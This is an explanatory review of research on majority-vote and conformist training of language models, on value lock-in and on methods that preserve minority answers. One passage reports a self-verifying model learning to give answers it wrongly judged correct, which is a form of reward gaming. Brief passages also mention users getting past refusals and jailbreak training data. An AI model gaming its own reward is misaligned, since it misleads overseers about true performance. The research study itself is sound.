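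*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) examines opinions on which the models have leanings of their own. It tests nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and replaces m in the formula with m + h, where h is the model's leaning. If s is 2, a group can remain stuck on the side its members don't favor as long as h is below about 0.27. An agent with a leaning of that size would choose its favored side 74% of the time in an evenly divided group, so an established majority can override even quite a strong preference. This can happen for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma and Gemini models, and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

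In one demonstration, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group changed sides and did not change back after the 35 left. The paper calls this "collective misalignment", which sounds worse than it is. The term covers any group that settles against its own leaning, even on a choice like cats versus dogs. The change is also stored only in the list of opinions that each agent reads, so an agent questioned alone still shows its original leaning, whereas majority-vote training would have changed its weights.

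### Four claims about lock-in

People use "lock-in" for claims at four different scales, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

Within a single training run, there is good evidence that short answers lock in, since leading answers that pass 95% rarely change afterwards. In the refusal experiments, conduct moved strongly in one direction, but Khattar and colleagues did not test whether further training could reverse it. Their results are therefore evidence that training amplifies conduct, but whether it also locks conduct in remains a guess.

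The imitation studies show that habits of language can accumulate across generations of models, but they do not track values. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that a model's preferences become harder to change as it becomes more capable, and that later models can inherit them. It proposes tests, such as measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse a refusal and how much capability the model loses in the process. The prediction about values remains a hypothesis until someone runs these tests on successive models.

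Of the four claims, the one with the least evidence is lock-in across developers, which would mean that competing companies' models converge on the same values and stay there. Models from several companies share mistakes and a tendency to follow majorities, but similarity at one moment doesn't show that the models will stay similar. The experiments described here also don't show whether any developer trains its models on majority votes about value questions. Methods for grouping open-ended responses make such training possible, but only a developer's account of its own training could show that it happens.

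The claim about society involves people as well as models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) analyzes a group of people who consult an AI system that learns from their beliefs. Each person treats the system's view as independent evidence, even though it partly repeats what they already believed, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's. With N − 1 people, the group becomes certain of a false belief whenever (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1. For 100 people, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

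This happens even though everybody keeps making noisy but unbiased observations of the truth. The evidence from observation grows steadily, while the confidence circulating in the loop grows exponentially. This result is less hopeful than Henrich and Boyd's, in which a minority of individual learners could correct an outdated majority. Their learners ignore what they copied when they get a clear cue, whereas these people add each new observation to a belief they already hold too confidently.

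In a simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 agents repeatedly consult an authority that summarized the agents' beliefs. On all four topics tested, the group moved to one extreme or the other. The same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, was used for both the agents and the authority, so its leanings could have contributed to the shift.

The data from real users are mixed. Over a year of ChatGPT conversations, the variety of value-related ideas in users' messages declined in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, variety turned downward at each of three dates when the service switched to a new model version. Among heavy users followed individually, all six measures of variety showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred.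 The evidence also concerns ordinary training on data from people, not majority voting.

### Could conformity protect good values?

A developer might want training to amplify the majority answer. Ren and colleagues call amplification "a double-edged sword" because it strengthens useful tendencies along with harmful ones. A model that refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time still fails about once in twenty attempts, so a persistent user will soon get past the refusal. A majority vote among 64 samples would almost always return the refusal, provided the program counts all refusals as the same answer. Training on that vote could remove most of the remaining failures.

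Conformity can also counteract drift. Suppose each generation of a model learns from the last, and 5% of the good responses turn bad each time. Under unbiased copying, a good response that starts at 100% falls to 36% after 20 generations and keeps falling. Under the rule of three, it would level off at 94%, as in the earlier example of biased learners, because voting reverses most of the loss in every generation. This is probably the best argument for conformist training on values, but it holds only for good responses that start above the tipping point.

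The protection therefore depends on the model already behaving well on the prompt. Developers may reasonably assume this for familiar requests, but they have the least reason to trust the most common response when a request is of a new kind. Also, if developers later decide that a common refusal was a mistake, the rare better response will keep losing votes until they supply outside data in its favor.

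This training can also damage other abilities. When Khattar and colleagues mixed WildJailbreak prompts into Llama-3-8B's training, harmful responses fell from 3% to zero, but mathematics accuracy ended at 6.2% instead of 14.0%. A developer might not accept that loss if the model already refused 97% of the time.

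## Experiments that weaken the majority's pull

If the majority's pull causes the damage in majority-vote training, weakening that pull should reduce it. Researchers have tried rewarding variety, giving less weight to doubtful votes, and checking answers with outside tools. They designed these methods to raise scores, not to test a theory of culture, so most comparisons change several things at once.

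### Rewarding unusual reasoning

EVOL-RL, Zhou and colleagues' method, keeps the majority vote. A response that matches the majority answer gets a reward between 0.5 and 1, and a valid response that doesn't match gets one between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, the reward is higher the more the response's reasoning differs from the others'. An entropy bonus also keeps the next-token probabilities spread out, and a looser clipping limit lets one update raise a rare token's probability further.

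EVOL-RL gives even the most novel minority response a lower reward than the least novel majority response. It therefore pushes final answers toward the majority, as TTRL does, and encourages variety only in the reasoning that leads to them. Among responses that reach $108, it gives higher rewards to those with more unusual reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. After plain TTRL, a single response was right 16.7% of the time, and at least one of 16 responses was right on 16.7% of the problems. The two figures can be equal only if the model is always right on five problems and always wrong on the other 25, the end state the conformist formula predicts. Before training, at least one of 16 responses was right on 32.4% of the problems, so TTRL roughly halved that share. With EVOL-RL, the figures were 20.6% for single responses and 40.9% for sets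 of 16. Averaged over two models, three training sets and five benchmarks, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by 5.3 points on single responses and 11.8 points on sets of 16.

They also looked at MATH-500 problems with a wrong majority answer and counted how many had at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105 this fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. The novelty reward is an unlikely direct cause, because it never makes a minority answer pay better than the majority one. The entropy bonus seems likelier. (The set of problems with wrong majorities also changes during training, which could account for some of the difference.)

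The effects of removing components are hard to interpret. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty reward did the most harm to the 16-response score on AIME 2024, which fell from 43.2% to 27.0%. After training on AIME 2024, removing the novelty reward did the least harm to that score. Removing the entropy bonus in that setting left single-response accuracy about where it was before training, but removing both the bonus and the looser clipping did less harm to that accuracy.

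The same additions also help when there is no vote, which is a more serious difficulty for the conformist account. When Zhou and colleagues added them to GRPO with an answer key, single-response accuracy rose by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025. Rad and colleagues showed that GRPO can crowd out all but one correct solution even with perfect rewards, so EVOL-RL is probably correcting for a problem with the optimizer as well as the vote. Its advantage over TTRL may also depend on the model. In *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), EVOL-RL on Qwen3-8B averaged 58.22% over four contests and benchmarks, against 58.21% for TTRL.

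### Protecting sizable minorities

TTRL-Guard, from Lin and colleagues, rewards minority answers. It is meant to act during the extinction window, while a correct answer can still win. The method tracks how often each question's majority answer changes. While the majority changes often, the method gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes (16 of 64) and shrinks the whole update for that question. Once a contested question has settled into strong agreement, the method randomly skips some of that question's updates.

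For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 60.2% of the problems got markedly worse under TTRL and 28.0% under TTRL-Guard, though Lin and colleagues elsewhere put the TTRL figure at 53.8%. Accuracy differed much less, at 52.1% with TTRL and 57.3% with TTRL-Guard. Both scores are below the 61.6% from Zuo and colleagues' shorter run of plain TTRL, so stopping TTRL early might have worked better than either.

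The drop in degraded problems fits the conformist account, but few of the protected minority answers became the most common. The full method's ratio of newly learned to degraded problems was 0.03, or about four learned problems out of 500. Shrinking the contested updates alone gave a ratio of 0.12. Since the full method had the lowest share of degraded problems, that variant must have learned at least 17. Adding the minority rewards and skipped updates seems to have protected more problems, but the model learned fewer new ones. Rewarding the second most common answer probably slows its loss without making it the most common.

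TTRL-Guard raised the average over four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. On Llama, SCOPE, the method introduced in *Beyond Majority Voting*, had a slightly higher average, at 29.6%, and did clearly better on MATH-500, at 61.7%.

### Discounting doubtful votes

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, replace the single pseudo-label with several. Each distinct answer among 16 responses takes a turn as the pseudo-label, and the program combines the resulting updates, giving more weight to more common answers. Suppose the weights equal the vote shares fⱼ. On each turn, a response earns 1 if it matches that turn's answer and 0 if not, and GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which is fⱼ. Before GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a response with answer i therefore has a total advantage of

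fᵢ − Σfⱼ².

This is the bracketed term in Denton and colleagues' formula. RESTRAIN keeps the conformist rule and its tipping point but reduces its strength to roughly that of the standard cultural model. With two answers at 0.60 and 0.40, the average pull toward the leader is 0.20, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary vote of 16. (The actual weights come from a bell-shaped function of the share, so the match is only approximate.)

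Two other rules penalize low agreement. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, the update makes all 16 responses less likely. Each question also has a fixed weight based on how much the model's answers agreed before training, so questions with low initial agreement count for less throughout training.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Plain TTRL collapsed after about 50 steps and averaged 42.2%. RESTRAIN stayed stable and averaged 51.0%, close to the 51.4% from training with an answer key. The averages are this close because of the science questions. On the four mathematics benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1% and training with the answer key averaged 49.0%, but RESTRAIN was 7 points ahead on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They suspect that training on the correct labels made the model overfit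 to mathematics, but they did not test this.

Their most useful experiment for this question restored the ordinary vote and kept the other two rules. Training collapsed, and the average fell to 37.5%, just below the untrained model's 38.0%. Because little else changed, this is good evidence that the strength of the majority's pull matters.

In another experiment, every answer got the same weight, and training collapsed even sooner. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes equal weights favor rare answers. With shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the common answer gets an advantage of −0.06 and each rare one gets +0.09. Most rare answers to mathematics problems are wrong, so this version would train the model toward its mistakes.

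The conformist formula doesn't explain why the penalty for very low agreement helps so much. Without the penalty, the average was 42.1%, no better than TTRL. Yet the penalty pushes equally against all 16 responses, so it favors none of their answers over the others.

Haoyu Wang and colleagues keep one pseudo-label per question but update the model more cautiously when the leading answer has a smaller share of the votes. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, trains on preference pairs and sets each question's temperature in proportion to that share. A lower temperature puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order, and these pairs change the model little.

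PC-Dr.DPO beat the best of three rivals in 18 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, tied it in four, and lost in six. In the other two, every method collapsed. Some of its largest wins came where plain TTRL lowered accuracy. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. An ablation supports the idea of caution more directly. When Haoyu Wang and colleagues used the same temperature for every question, Qwen2.5-3B scored 42.0% on AMC instead of 45.8%.

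One part of the method strengthens lock-in. The first time all responses to a question agree, the program stores them, and if a later vote picks a different answer, it trains the model to imitate the stored responses. It does this whether the stored answer is right or wrong, yet removing this step lowered Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. The result makes sense if most unanimous answers are right and most later reversals come from interference between questions.

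Neither RESTRAIN nor PC-Dr.DPO can detect when a large majority is wrong, because both measure reliability only by agreement. If 60 of 64 responses to the restaurant question give the wrong answer, $96, both methods treat that label as reliable and train the model strongly toward it. Haoyu Wang and colleagues accept this limit and address only sampling variation.

SCOPE weights each vote by the model's confidence in the steps of its reasoning. It also divides the responses into subgroups and gives each one its own pseudo-label from a fresh resample of the votes, so when the vote is close, it can reward different answers in different subgroups. This resembles a population of separate learners more than a single vote does. SCOPE beat TTRL by 1.8 to 4.4 points on average across four models. But the confidence comes from the same model as the votes, and a model can be as confident about a mistake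 it always makes as about a correct answer.

### Checking answers with a tool

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* supplements the majority vote with evidence from running code. A second language model, the verifier, turns the calculation in each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the response's answer. A response that passes this check counts as several votes (five in the best setting), while a response that fails still counts as one vote. The rest of the TTRL loop stays the same.

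Verified voting beat plain TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks. The average gain per model was modest, between 1.5 and 2.9 points. The largest single gain was for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, which rose from 15.8% to 20.8%, equivalent to solving one and a half more problems out of 30.

The verifier was not very accurate. For that model, it passed 51.5% of the correct responses, and its reported error rates imply that it also passed somewhat more than a fifth of the wrong ones. Wrong responses were so common that most of the responses it passed were wrong. It still helped because correct responses were more than twice as likely to pass as wrong ones.

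If a response gets five votes for a pass and one for a fail, then at these rates a correct response carries 1 + 4 × 0.515, or about 3.1 votes on average, and a wrong one about 1.9. With two possible answers, the correct one becomes the likelier winner at about 38% of the responses instead of 50%. A perfect verifier would lower this to 17%. The calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to pass any wrong response. This is optimistic because the program follows the response's own reasoning, so a popular mistake in setting up the problem could pass every time.

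Discarding every response that failed verification worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed, which is expected because the verifier rejects nearly half of the correct responses. Verifying responses was also a better use of computation than sampling more of them for the vote. On AIME, 16 responses with verification scored 20.0%, while 64 without it scored 15.8%.

The contribution of running code is less clear. When the verifier judged responses without running anything, AIME accuracy reached 18.3%, already half of the gain. The verifier could hardly have supplied the answers, since it scores only 1.7% on AIME itself. Verification also changed the winning answer on 12.9% of the MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of the AIME questions, although Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained most on AIME. If the gains came simply from corrected votes, we would expect a larger gain on MATH-500 than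 on AIME, unless many of the MATH-500 changes replaced one wrong answer with another or a right answer with a wrong one.

In another run, the model being trained could call tools while it worked, and an ordinary majority vote over the results set the label. Its accuracy fell below that of plain TTRL. The researchers attribute this to faulty tool calls, whose errors the vote reinforced.

A test on logic puzzles gave a much larger effect. Each puzzle has two characters, and the model must work out whether each one always lies. The verifier translated solutions into logical constraints for a solver program to check. Accuracy started at 52.1%, fell to 48.6% with plain TTRL and rose to 78.5% with verification. If the translation is correct, the solver can fully solve the puzzle, so this check is close to an answer key.

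### Self-verification and individual learning

He and colleagues tested whether a model can act as its own verifier. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 30 from 4, 6 and 9 requires a search, but checking (9 − 4) × 6 takes only two steps of arithmetic. The model wrote solutions, judged each one in a separate prompt, and was rewarded according to those judgments.

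Both models that He and colleagues trained, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with a reward for confidence. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate, apparently because the model was learning to give answers that it wrongly judged correct, but they then recovered while true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model went from above 60% to above 80%. The experiment shows that self-verification can work on an easily checked task, but it did not include a majority-vote run, so it doesn't show how self-verification compares with voting.

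They classify self-verification as an external reward, but whether it is one depends on the meaning of "external". The model judges each response without regard to how many others agree, so the judgment is not conformist. But it is not an independent observation either, because the same weights produce the solution and the judgment. Executed code is more independent, since the arithmetic happens outside the model even if the model wrote the program.

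The individual learning in Henrich and Boyd's simulation is even more independent. Their learners get cues from the environment, and in the example where 32% of individuals find the right behavior alone, fewer than 1% settle on the wrong one. The Python check approved more wrong responses than right ones, but it can still play a similar role by giving a correct minority extra support that does not depend on its size. The check accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and the difference between the two rates, which Rad and colleagues call J, is about 0.3.

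### Does rephrasing count as new evidence?

Co-Reward trains the model on differently worded versions of the same question and rewards answers that agree with the majority across the versions. A second wording may expose a mistake that depends on how the question is phrased, but a model that misunderstands the subject will probably make the same mistake on both versions, as happened with most of the financial errors that Bahuguna cites. He et al. therefore class the method as an internal reward.

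The results give little sign that rephrasing supplies new evidence. In Haoyu Wang and colleagues' 30 comparisons, Co-Reward did worse than TTRL in 23 and better in two. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, the rephrasing method averaged 52.5% on Qwen3-8B, compared with 58.2% for TTRL. Zhou and colleagues found it better than TTRL on both AIME contests for single responses, though not on MATH-500. Rephrasing seems to provide another, perhaps more varied, sample of the model's opinions, but not a check on whether they are true.

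### Anticonformity and changing conformity

In cultural models, anticonformity means adopting a common variant less often than its share, which the two-variant formula represents with a negative D. With D = −1, a share of 0.90 falls to 0.83, 0.73 and 0.64 over three generations and continues toward one half. Both variants survive, but if the 90% answer was correct, accuracy falls toward 50%. With more than two answers, Denton and colleagues' formula with a negative D moves all the shares toward equality, so on a question with one correct answer and 20 different wrong ones, accuracy would approach 5%.

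A stronger bias toward the less common variant can keep the population from settling. Suppose each learner sees 64 demonstrators and always adopts the less common of the two variants present. A variant with a share of 0.60 falls to 0.05 in the next generation, then rises to 0.97, then falls to 0.15. Both variants persist, but only by alternating as the more common one.

Conformity can also vary over time. When a variant is very rare, the formula multiplies its share by about 1 − D in each generation. If D alternates between 0.5 (conformity) and −0.5 (anticonformity), the share halves and then grows by half, so it loses a quarter every two generations, and the two effects do not cancel out. Near an even split, the two variants' shares instead move slowly toward each other. If the first generation is conformist, the leading variant takes over when its starting share is above about 76% and drifts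 back toward half when it is below that.

This favors early intervention. TTRL-Guard adjusts its pull in response to the votes rather than on a fixed schedule, but it too protects minority answers mostly while the vote is close. An answer that has fallen to 1% would need much stronger support, and it couldn't receive any until it appeared in a batch.

Denton and colleagues cite fruit flies that followed a modest majority more often than its share, but a very large majority less often than its share. A population with this rule could settle into a state with a clear leader and a surviving minority. If the leader is a correct answer with a share of 75%, a single response is wrong a quarter of the time, but a vote among 64 responses would almost always return the right answer. Keeping variety in the model would therefore mainly affect people who want one quick answer, while users willing to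 pay for the extra responses would lose almost no accuracy.

EVOL-RL largely avoids even this drawback in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because it encourages different routes to an answer more than different answers. RESTRAIN's failure with equal weights suggests that encouraging every rare answer mostly reinforces mistakes, at least in mathematics.

### Questions without an outside check

Value questions seldom allow the kind of check that worked for logic puzzles. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack clear criteria even for whether two responses agree. For a question about mandatory voting, a program could check some of the facts in a response, such as whether turnout rose in a country that made voting mandatory, and discount responses that get them wrong. But careful responses on both sides would pass, leaving a disagreement about how to weigh turnout against the freedom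 to stay at home, which no calculation can settle.

A survey would bring in information from outside the model about what people think, but it would not show which side is right. The developer would have to choose whom to ask, and training on the most popular reply would replace the model's majority with a human one. The developer can also use a written policy to check conduct, such as whether a response reveals private data. But it matters who wrote the policy, and it will not cover every case.

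Methods that preserve variety need no such check, but they can't distinguish a minority opinion from a minority failure. Rewarding every answer that gets at least a quarter of the votes could keep both sides of the voting debate available. But if 30% of a model's responses to a request for a poison recipe comply in much the same words, the same rule would reward those too. A developer would have to make a value judgment beforehand about which prompts should get varied answers.
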